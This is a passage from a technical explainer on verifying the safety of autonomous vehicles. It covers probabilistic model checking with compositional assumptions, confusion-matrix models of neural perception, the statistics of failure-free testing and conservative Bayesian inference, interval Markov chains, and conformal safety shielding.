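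The same calculation can turn a system requirement into a limit on the sensor. If the sensor sends the warning with probability p, the system works with probability at least 0.9 + 0.1p. A requirement of 0.97 therefore needs p to be at least 0.7, so the sensor may fail to send up to 30 percent of its warnings.

In the pedestrian example, the assumption could be that *sense* misses the pedestrian on both looks with probability at most s. The first check computes mc from a model of *sense* and compares it with s. The second check covers only the planner and the brakes, and gives a collision probability of at most 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)(1 − r). The highest permitted s is again 0.00603. The maker of *sense* needs to know only this number and what counts as a miss.

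When two automata take a step together, their random outcomes are independent. Engineers therefore have to model a common cause such as snow explicitly, for example as a third component that affects both.

Further rules cover chains of several components, expected costs, and pairs of components that each rely on an assumption about the other. For all of these rules, engineers have to choose what the assumption is about. The software can calculate the 0.8 or the 0.7, but an engineer has to notice that the order of the warning and the shutdown signal matters. Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote all their assumptions by hand, although related work had begun to generate some automatically. They left open whether a suitable assumption always exists when the system meets its requirement.

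They tested the method on an algorithm that lets computers in a network agree on a value, and on a protocol that gives a new device a network address. Three of the results show what it can gain and lose:

| Model | States in the whole system | Time, whole system | Time, separate checks | Failure probability, whole system | Upper bound, separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, small version | 1.4 million | 3,589 s | 24 s | 0.229 | 0.229 |
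| Agreement, large version | 2 billion | Out of memory | 243 s | – | 0.0006 |
| Network address | 1.9 million | 142 s | 32 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the network address, the bound is more than 9,000 times the true value. If the limit were 0.000001, the protocol would meet it easily, but the separate checks couldn't show that because the assumption leaves out too much about how the components behave.

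### Neural perception in changing conditions

Neither approach includes a way to model a neural network with millions of internal connections. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, replace the network and its sensor with a table whose size doesn't depend on the size of the network. For each true state of the vehicle, they count how often the network produces each possible output on a set of test images. If it outputs "centred" for 900 out of 1,000 images of a centred aircraft, the corresponding probability in the Markov chain is 0.9.

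They make a separate table for each set of conditions. Their main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from a taxiway's centre line and which way it is pointing. It classified the direction correctly for 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. The model divides the aircraft's position into five ranges and its direction into three. An error means straying more than 8 metres from the centre line or turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

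A scenario is a fixed number of steps under one set of conditions, here 20 steps in bright or dark light. For each scenario, the software computes a summary with two parts: the probability of an error from each starting state, and the probability of ending in each of the other states. If b₁ and b₂ are the lists of error probabilities for two scenarios, and the table A₁ contains the probabilities of where the first one ends, the error probabilities for both in a row are

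b₁ + A₁b₂.

The second example is a simulated F1Tenth model race car, which uses laser distance measurements to drive around a track. Its scenarios are straight sections, left turns and right turns, and an error means hitting the edge or taking too long. The table gives the worst error probability if the vehicle starts in the centre and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least about 0.9:

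| Aircraft | Error probability | Car | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | Four straights | 0.00 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | Four right turns | 0.069 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | Four left turns | 0.338 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | Right, two straights, right | 0.060 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 | Right, two straights, left | 0.514 |

Pooling all the images would overstate the aircraft's danger in bright light tenfold and understate it in the dark. The car's results also depend on the order of the sections. A single left turn after two straights is worse than four left turns in a row, so engineers can't add up a fixed error probability for each section.

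Often nobody knows the order in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a set of starting conditions with two properties. From any of them, every scenario has an error probability of at most ε, and a vehicle that finishes without an error is back within the set. After k scenarios in any order, the error probability is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For straight sections alone, ε is 0, so the car never makes an error however long the track is. For right turns and straights in any order, the lowest ε Watson and colleagues found was 0.13, which gives an upper bound of 43 percent on the probability of error over four sections. For bright and dark light in any order, they used 0.306, and the bound reaches 84 percent after five scenarios. These bounds are valid but too loose to support a safety case. Watson and colleagues advise treating the high error probabilities with caution because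 the models are so simplified.

The tables could also make a system look too safe, because the Markov chain draws an answer from the table independently at each step. On a real taxiway, a mistake on one image probably makes the same mistake more likely on the next, as with the two looks at a pedestrian.

### When a component changes

Components change throughout development, so it matters how much of an analysis engineers have to repeat:

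| Method | A known part gets a new failure probability | A part gets a new internal design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model checking | Solve the whole model again | Rebuild and solve the whole model |
| Parametric formula | Insert the new number | Compute the formula again |
| Separate checks | Check the part against its assumption | Check the part against its assumption |
| Scenario summaries | Recompute the affected summaries | Recompute the affected summaries |

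If the brakes fail in 4 encounters per 1,000 instead of 3, engineers can put the new rate into the existing pedestrian formula. Adding a third look by the sensor requires a new formula, because the sensor now misses the pedestrian only if all three looks fail. With separate checks, the planner and brakes need no new analysis after that change, provided that *sense* stays within 0.00603. If it doesn't, engineers have to loosen the assumption and check whether the system still meets its requirement.

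The summaries for the aircraft took about 80 seconds to compute on a laptop, and those for the car took about six minutes. The error probabilities for all the sequences in the study then took less than 0.2 seconds. Computing summaries isn't worthwhile for short sequences, because PRISM analysed two bright scenarios directly in 7 seconds. It needed 482 seconds for 64 in a row. PRISM's parametric model checking took 7 seconds for one bright scenario and exceeded its default memory of 1 GB for two.

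A new lighting condition adds one summary and leaves the old ones valid, but a new controller or a retrained network changes all of them. After retraining the network, the developers first have to run it on the test images again. They can reuse the old images if they haven't trained the network on them. If they replace the camera, they need new images for every position, direction and lighting condition, and collecting those will take far longer than 80 seconds.

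## Finding out how often components fail

So far, all the failure probabilities in the pedestrian formula have been assumptions. Engineers can replace them with figures from hardware failure data, records of vehicles in use, tests, simulation and expert judgement. How much evidence they need depends mainly on how low the limit is.

### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each encounter, independently of the others. It gets through n encounters without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the component meets its limit, n has to be so large that a component exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of at most 0.05:

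(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and −ln(1 − p) is almost the same as p when p is small.

| Requirement | Limit | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| *Sense* | 0.006 per encounter | 498 |
| *Act* | 0.003 per encounter | 998 |
| *Plan* | 0.001 per encounter | 2,995 |
| Impacts above 40 km/h, urban road at 50 km/h | 0.000001 per encounter | 3 million |
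| One failure per billion hours | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

One failure during the test raises the number of trials to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to 6.3/p.

A component that fails more often than its limit allows has at most a 5 percent chance of passing such a test. This doesn't mean that a component that passes has a 95 percent probability of meeting its limit. Components that meet their limits often fail the test. If *sense* really fails in 3 encounters per 1,000, which is half its limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 498 encounters without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

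Confidence also drops when engineers add the limits together. If *sense*, *plan* and *act* each pass at 95 percent confidence, the union bound supports only 85 percent confidence in the total of 0.01. For 95 percent confidence overall, each component needs about 4.1/p trials.

If a vehicle driving at 50 km/h on an urban road has one encounter every 1,000 hours, it would need 57 years of non-stop driving to record 498 encounters. Engineers can stage encounters on a test track or record them on busier streets, but then they have to show that these are as difficult as the ones the vehicle will meet.

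### Hardware data and field records

Large numbers of trials are easiest to collect for mass-produced hardware. Showing that a brake valve fails less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million failure-free hours, which 10,000 cars with the same valve accumulate in 3,000 hours each. The result applies to valves of the same design in similar use. Popov, Strigini and colleagues put hardware errors at around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), and consider them less important than other problems, such as a badly trained perception network.

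Field records can also show that software is reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year, until a large outage in January 1990. But such records exist only after many copies have been in use for years, and they depend on how the software is used, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

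For a new product, developers may point to earlier ones that they built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how far this argument goes. If someone knows nothing about a development method except that all n earlier products met their target, the probability that the next one will too is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

After ten successes, the probability that the new product meets its target is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that it misses. They think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because new products are rarely similar enough to the old ones.

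### Rates too low to test

Aviation faced very low limits on failure probability decades before driverless cars did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

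Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that handles ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing, while a system with the same target that receives one input per day needs 1.3 years. So it may be possible to test an emergency shutdown system but not a planner that makes several decisions per second. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually need more time per input, and that someone has to check whether each answer was correct.

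Another idea is to fix every bug that testing reveals and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as researchers removed bugs. The flight target requires about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the model, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

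The method has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause failures most often show up first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which most growth models ignore.

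*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its strictest level, but that the standard also notes how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

### Failure rates for software

Software has a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out, because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive at random. In Butler and Finelli's model, software that receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p has a failure rate of K × p per hour.

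The failure rate of software is harder to measure than that of mechanical parts. An engineer who sees a beam hold far more than its normal load can conclude that it will be safe under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can't reason this way about software, because a tiny change in the input can change the output completely, and nobody knows which inputs count as a heavier load. Redundancy helps less than one might hope, because even programs written independently by separate teams are both more likely to fail on the difficult inputs, much as two different sensors both fail in fog.

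Experts still disagreed about this two decades later. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners rejected probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Others used the impossibility of testing to defend certification without any probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini reply that even choosing between these positions depends on which practices make accidents less likely, which is a question about probabilities. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do.

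### Driverless miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless vehicles would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless vehicles are at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). The 255 million miles that Krook cites presumably come from a slightly higher death rate. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, with some deaths along the way, would take about 5 billion miles.

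Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, with about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injuries than human drivers would have had. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would give only 75 percent confidence that the vehicles' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence about them came much sooner. An early comparison covered just over 7 million miles, and Popov and colleagues note that it already showed fewer minor accidents, with statistically significant differences in some places.

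Companies update their software and move into new cities while they collect these miles. When the miles are added up, older ones should count in full as evidence about the vehicle now on the road only if those changes made nothing worse.

### Simulation and expert judgement

Simulation solves the shortage of test miles. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on real roads. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems (2021)* suggests that testing a complete system may be feasible if developers can automate the tests or have a realistic simulation they trust.

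How far the result can be trusted then depends on the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts remained about whether the test equipment worked and whether the program that checked the answers was correct. Vaicenavicius and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can build a sufficiently accurate model of the relevant parts of the real world, or justify the claim that it is accurate. Three million simulated encounters without a failure would support an upper limit of 0.000001 on the probability of failure per encounter, but only in the simulated world. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator leaves out something that makes the detector fail, more runs won't reduce that chance.

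Someone has to judge how large such doubts are. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important because safety claims are rarely certain. For example, an expert might say "I am 90 percent confident that the failure probability is below 0.001", based on how carefully the developers worked. The weak point is the inference from development practices to a failure probability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even the engineers who use IEC 61508 didn't agree on what failure rate one may claim for software developed with the practices for a given integrity level.

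### Combining prior evidence with tests

Bayesian inference combines such a judgement with test results. It starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the data. Littlewood and Strigini show how little the data contribute if the prior represents complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

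t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. An assessor can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system has a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failing only if they thought the chance was nearly that high before the test.

The prior therefore matters a great deal, but hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, experts only have to make statements they can defend. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

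Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. Suppose experts are confident to a degree θ that the failure probability is at most ε, the developers' goal, and want to claim that it is at most p, a looser limit. If the test produces no failures, the worst case is that the good systems only just reach the goal and the bad ones only just miss the limit. The odds in favour of the claim after n trials are then

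θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

In their example, the experts are 90 percent sure that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, while the claim is only that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The odds therefore start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95 percent requires odds of 19 to 1, so the tests have to multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the experts are only 10 percent sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the cars need 476 million miles, much more than RAND's figure.

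The same formula applies to *sense*. If experts are 80 percent sure that it fails in at most 6 encounters per 10,000, a tenth of its limit, 288 failure-free encounters are enough instead of 498. If they are 50 percent sure, it takes 544, and if they are already 95 percent sure, it takes none. The method is therefore reliable only if the experts have good reasons for their initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this belief on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, on simulation, and on how often similar systems turned out to be as good as their developers thought. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of fewer than 6 failures per 10,000 encounters, because the experts did not say how likely lower rates are.

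Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much further testing the vehicle needs, beyond the 69 million miles, after a move to another city or a software update. If the experts are certain that the change makes nothing worse, it needs none. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80 percent sure, another 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the 90 percent confidence in the goal applied only to the old city or version.

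A more conservative prior can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many failure-free demands it takes to be 99 percent sure that software will handle the next 46 correctly. A prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely gives 4,602. If the assessor commits only to a few features of that prior, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. With some statements about the prior, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure. Earlier work they cite found that even slight dependence between successive demands can also change the results a lot.

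A conservative estimate of a failure probability can go directly into a Markov chain. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, model an underwater robot that turns valves and may suffer a catastrophic failure when visibility is low. Nobody has seen this failure, so dividing failures by trials would give a probability of 0. They instead start from 90 percent confidence that the failure is impossible. After n visits to the dangerous state without a catastrophe, the probability of one on the next visit is then at most about 0.04/n. For 1,000 visits this is 0.00004, whereas starting from complete ignorance would give about 0.001. In their simulated missions, the estimate was 0.000032 and the true value, which they had set, was 0.00001. They then use PRISM to compute the probability that the robot's next mission ends in a catastrophe.

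### From a confusion matrix to transition probabilities

For the taxiing aircraft, Watson and colleagues counted the network's outputs for each true state. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. An invented one for pedestrians might look like this:

| What was there | Network reports a pedestrian | Network reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| No pedestrian | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

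Dividing each row by its total gives transition probabilities. When there is a pedestrian, the chain moves to *planning* with probability 0.95 and to *second look* with probability 0.05. When there is none, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily with probability 0.01. In 2024 Radu Calinescu and colleagues used confusion matrices in this way to design controllers for systems with neural perception. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang apply the same division to a robot's movements. They sort its distance from the nearest obstacle into risk levels and count how often the robot moves from one level to another.

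Dividing by the row totals is important because the network's accuracy over all the images, 98.6 percent, mostly reflects how many of them contain no pedestrian. Adding more images of empty streets to the test set would raise this figure without making the network any better at detecting pedestrians.

Empty cells also cause problems. If the network had detected all 1,000 pedestrians, the division would give a miss probability of 0, and the model checker would treat a miss as impossible. Engineers could conclude only that the probability is below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Adding one miss to the count, as BMW's engineers do for their sensors, avoids the zero. Another option is to enter a range for each probability instead of a single number.

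### Images that fail together

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image tends to miss them in the next, so a test on many images may prove less than it seems to. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes in 498 images. If these come from 498 different encounters, they support the limit of 0.006. If they come from 25 encounters with about 20 images each, and the detector always either sees a pedestrian throughout or misses them throughout, the test amounts to only 25 trials and supports a limit of about 0.11, almost twenty times higher.

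The matrix gives only the probability that the detector misses on the first of the two looks in the Markov chain. Engineers can find the probability of a second miss by making a separate matrix for second looks, using only the encounters in which the first look failed. If the detector misses again in 25 of the 50 encounters, the probability is 0.5, well above the permitted 0.12.

This second matrix has far less data. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of a second miss after a first is at most 0.12, engineers need 24 first misses, none followed by a second, which takes about 480 encounters. Testing both looks together takes 498 encounters, so splitting *sense* into two looks saves almost no testing unless engineers have some other reason to believe the misses are independent.

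Successive miles driven by a whole vehicle may also be dependent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2022)* extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case and finds that failures in consecutive miles require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

### Test data that differ from use

A detector's error rate also depends on where and when people use it. Suppose it misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 20 percent at night, and that the two looks are independent once the lighting is known (invented figures). The test images are 10 percent night scenes, but the vehicle has 40 percent of its encounters at night:

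| | Test images | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on one look | 0.029 | 0.086 |
| Two misses, calculated from the pooled matrix | 0.0008 | 0.0074 |
| Two misses, calculated separately for day and night | 0.0041 | 0.0161 |

The highest permitted probability of two misses is 0.00603. The vehicle stays within this limit on the test images but exceeds it by a factor of almost three in use. Pooling makes things worse because it hides that a first miss usually happens at night, when a second is also likely.

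Separate matrices, like Watson and colleagues' tables for bright and dark images, solve the problem for conditions that engineers have thought of and can measure. Engineers can combine the matrices according to how often the vehicle will meet each condition. The matrices don't help with a kind of weather or clothing that nobody considered. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that tests in one environment couldn't predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to compare the difficulty of the two.

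Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a partial answer for cameras. From the original test data, they calculate a range for each of the vision system's error probabilities and prove a safety limit that holds for any error probabilities within these ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its true error rates lie within the same ranges. If that probability is high, engineers can keep the old safety limit with that much confidence, but if it is low, the limit may not apply. In two simulated examples, one of them a car that uses a camera to climb a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. It still requires the vehicle's true position for every image collected in the new environment.

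### From malfunctions to accidents at intersections

Failure probabilities for perception and planning don't by themselves show how often people get hurt, so Popov and colleagues connect the two with a model of a car driving on multilane roads with intersections. The model has eight main states, one for each combination of open road or intersection, fast or slow, and braking or not. Braking means there is a hazard ahead, such as a car slowing down. An accident above 15 metres per second (54 km/h) counts as serious and a slower one as minor.

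They estimated how often the car moves between these states from recordings of human drivers, counting any deceleration of at least 2 m/s² as a response to a hazard. No suitable data existed for how often a hazard turns into an accident, so they tried a range of values. The results for 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving, include these:

| Failures in all hazardous states | Serious accident | Minor accident |
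|---|---|---|
| Perception initially overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception initially overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |
| Driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1.2% | just over 2% |

The driving policy is the software that decides how to respond, including any safety monitor. A 1.2 percent chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours equals about one per 750,000 hours, which would narrowly miss a target of one per million hours. Reducing the policy's failure rate tenfold reduces the accident probability about tenfold. When perception and policy could both fail, the policy's failure rate for hazards detected in time mostly determined the accident probability.

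This doesn't show that perception matters less in real cars. The car in the model brakes for hazards many times an hour, so if it overlooks 1 in 1,000, it must overlook many in a year. Its probability of an accident is still only about 0.2 percent, so nearly all overlooked hazards in the model must end harmlessly, usually because the car detects them a moment later. How often they do is one of the values nobody has measured. The recordings are also of human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a different distance may meet different hazards.

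The model is more informative about where failures matter. At high speed, the same rate of perception failures caused more serious accidents on open roads than at intersections, while at low speed, failures at intersections did more harm. Developers could use such results to decide which detector to improve first, or which figures they need to measure accurately. Popov and colleagues don't expect the model to replace accident statistics, because by the time there are enough accidents to estimate all its inputs, counting the accidents would give a more precise accident rate.

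## Checking requirements when the probabilities are uncertain

An ordinary Markov chain needs one exact probability for each transition. If engineers estimate these probabilities from a small test, the system may pass or fail the check by chance.

Suppose the sensor really misses 8 percent of pedestrians on the first look and misses 10 percent of those again on the second (invented figures). With the same planner and brakes as before, the collision probability is 0.012, so the vehicle fails the requirement P≤0.01[F collision]. The engineers don't know these rates, so they estimate them from a test of 500 encounters, which on average includes four pedestrians missed on both looks. In 43 percent of such tests there are three or fewer, so the estimated collision probability is below 0.01 and the model checker finds that the vehicle meets the requirement.

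### Intervals in place of probabilities

An interval Markov chain has a range for each transition probability, such as 0.03 to 0.08. The true probabilities of the transitions out of a state must still sum to 1. Interval Markov decision processes add choices of action, and robust Markov models allow sets of probabilities that aren't simple intervals.

The model checker computes the highest and lowest probability that any permitted values can produce. It uses value iteration again, but in each round it also picks the worst or best probabilities for every state. Suppose, with invented figures, that after a braking request the car brakes fully with probability 0.9 to 0.99, weakly with probability 0.005 to 0.08, and not at all with probability 0.001 to 0.01. These outcomes lead to a collision with probability 0, 0.1 and 1 respectively. For the worst case, the model checker starts with the three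 lower limits, which sum to 0.906. It then assigns the remaining 0.094 to the most dangerous outcomes first, raising each to its upper limit before moving to the next. That gives 0.01 for no braking, 0.08 for weak braking and 0.91 for full braking, and a collision probability of 0.018. For the best case, it assigns the remainder to the safest outcomes first and gets 0.0019.

In the pedestrian chain, suppose that tests put the probability of a first miss, m, between 0.03 and 0.08, and the probability of a second miss after a first, c, between 0.03 and 0.3. The planner still fails with probability 0.001 and the brakes with probability 0.003. The best case is

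0.97 × 0.003997 + 0.03 × (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.003997) ≈ 0.005,

and the worst case is

0.92 × 0.003997 + 0.08 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.003997) ≈ 0.028.

The requirement would be proved for all permitted values if the worst case were at most 0.01, and refuted for all of them if the best case were above 0.01. Here 0.01 lies between the best and worst cases, so the answer is undecided. The software could split the ranges into smaller ones and show which values would pass, but only new data can show which values the real sensor has.

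The data have to be about the second look. The vehicle passes if mc is at most 0.00603, as the formula for the pedestrian chain showed. Knowing m exactly would never settle the matter, because for every m from 0.03 to 0.08 some permitted values of c pass and others fail. Knowing c often would:

| Probability of a second miss (c) | Result if m is between 0.03 and 0.08 |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.075 | Passes |
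| 0.075 to 0.201 | Depends on m |
| Above 0.201 | Fails |

To show with 95 percent confidence that c is at most 0.075, engineers need 39 first misses, none followed by a second miss. At a first-miss rate of 5 percent, that takes about 780 encounters. They could instead count double misses, which takes fewer encounters but doesn't show which look to improve.

### Confidence is not a failure probability

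The ranges come from data, so they can be wrong too. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated tests. By the union bound, three component bounds at 95 percent each all hold with at least 85 percent confidence, even if the tests are related, for example because they use the same recordings. For 95 percent confidence in all three, each bound needs about 98.3 percent confidence.

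When a model has many ranges, each one needs still higher confidence. With 20 ranges, 95 percent confidence overall requires 99.75 percent for each. If a detector missed nobody in 1,000 independent encounters, going from 95 to 99.75 percent confidence raises the upper end of the two-sided interval for its miss probability from 0.37 to 0.67 percent.

The 85 percent measures how reliable the testing procedure is, while the limit of 0.01 applies to how often encounters end in a collision. If one of the bounds is wrong, it is wrong for every vehicle with that design, so driving more of them won't average the error out. High confidence also can't make up for a high failure probability. If the limit is 1 collision in 100 encounters, 99.9 percent confidence that the rate is at most 5 in 100 doesn't satisfy it, but 80 percent confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 might, if the assessor accepts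 80 percent.

### Conservative models of a detector

A detector's error rate changes with distance, so engineers often divide the distance into bins and use one detection probability for each. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a confidence interval for each bin isn't enough. In its synthetic example, the detector recognises an obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. If one bin covers this range, the average detection probability is about 0.5. Collecting more data narrows the interval around 0.5, which is wrong at both ends of the bin.

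They therefore fit a smooth curve to the detection rates at all distances, measure how much it changes within a bin (here about 0.24), and widen the bin's interval by that amount in both directions. Narrower bins need less widening, but each contains fewer images, which makes the original confidence interval wider. To get the confidence they want for the whole model, they divide the permitted error among the bins using the union bound.

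With that confidence, the true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the lowest and highest values that PRISM computes. This guarantee rests on the assumptions that the model includes everything the real car and controller can do, and that the widening covers the real variation within every bin. Cleaveland and colleagues found that the second assumption largely held in their case studies, but they leave the theory to future work.

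The method was tested on an emergency braking system that uses the neural network YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. Driving towards a stationary car 500 times at 6 metres per second produced a dataset of 181,000 images. The braking system was then run 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so with 95 percent confidence the collision probability is between 0.62 and 0.70.

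The computed range was consistent with this result for every bin width tested. Models with single estimates were never consistent with it, and confidence intervals without the widening were consistent only when the bins were narrow. In the synthetic example, however, the computed range was very wide when the bins were large.

The confidence intervals are calculated as if the 181,000 images were independent, but each run contributed about 360 successive images, so they contain less information than 181,000 independent images would.

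### Carrying a guarantee into a new environment

The method of Peper and colleagues, which checks whether an old safety limit still applies in new conditions, keeps three probabilities apart:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Probability that the original data produce ranges that miss the true error rates |
| β | Highest probability of failure for any error rates within the ranges |
| γ | Probability, given the new data, that the new environment's error rates lie outside the ranges |

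In the original environment, a run is guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 1 − β, with confidence at least 1 − α, if the data are independent samples from that environment. In a new environment, 1 − γ replaces 1 − α, and the new data have to represent the new environment. Unlike 1 − α, 1 − γ is a Bayesian probability, calculated by first treating all possible error rates as equally likely and then updating with the new data.

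In one simulation, an agent has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the target is. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. At α = 0.05, the model gave a lower bound of 0.69 on the probability of success from the starting corner.

Such guarantees can be far below the real performance. In the experiment with changed environments, the guaranteed minimum was 0.58, but the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs in each unchanged environment. The guarantees also depend heavily on tile size. In a separate test, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998.

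To simulate a changed environment, the researchers shifted the estimates of the target's position. A shift of 2.45 units cut the success rate to about 50 percent. The calculated value of 1 − γ was zero with this shift and between 0.65 and 0.78 without it. The method separated shifted and unshifted cases perfectly, but the researchers had left out smaller shifts because they couldn't classify them with certainty. Moderate changes, such as a slightly dirtier lens, may be much harder to recognise.

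Peper and colleagues calculate 1 − γ for each tile and report the median, because tiles with little data would otherwise lower the result. The reported values therefore also don't measure confidence in the whole model. If 20 tiles each had a value of 0.78 and were independent, the probability that all of them fit would be under 1 percent. α has a similar problem, because their algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. The ranges would need to be wider to give 95 percent confidence in the entire model.

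For the car that climbs a hill using a camera, they report a success probability of at least 0.9991. But in both reported starting positions, the car was already close to the top and moving at or near its maximum speed.

### Conformal shielding

A shield is a program that blocks dangerous actions while the system is running. For each state, it lists the actions that keep the risk of failure within a limit. It works only if the system identifies its current state correctly, which a neural network can fail to do.

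In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network return a set of possible states instead of a single one. Conformal prediction uses a separate collection of labelled images to adjust the size of these sets, so that the set contains the true state with at least the probability the designers choose, such as 95 percent. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set.

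The 95 percent guarantee requires the new images and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than requiring them to be independent and from the same distribution. The guarantee is also an average over all images, so in some states the set may omit the true state more than 5 percent of the time. Finally, the guarantee applies to one image at a time. If errors were independent, the probability of the set omitting the true state at least once in 30 steps could be as high as 79 percent.

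What the shield guarantees about safety is more limited. For a system with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

where λ is the highest risk the shield allows for an action. The system must start in a safe state and never get stuck without a permitted action. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96 percent, which is hardly reassuring. Getting it down to 1 percent would require λ to be about 0.0003.

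For imperfect perception, they leave the guarantees for a single action and for a whole run to future work. One difficulty is that the shield changes how the vehicle moves, so the vehicle meets different situations from those in the labelled images. They suggest collecting new images with the shield switched on, adjusting the sets again and repeating the process.

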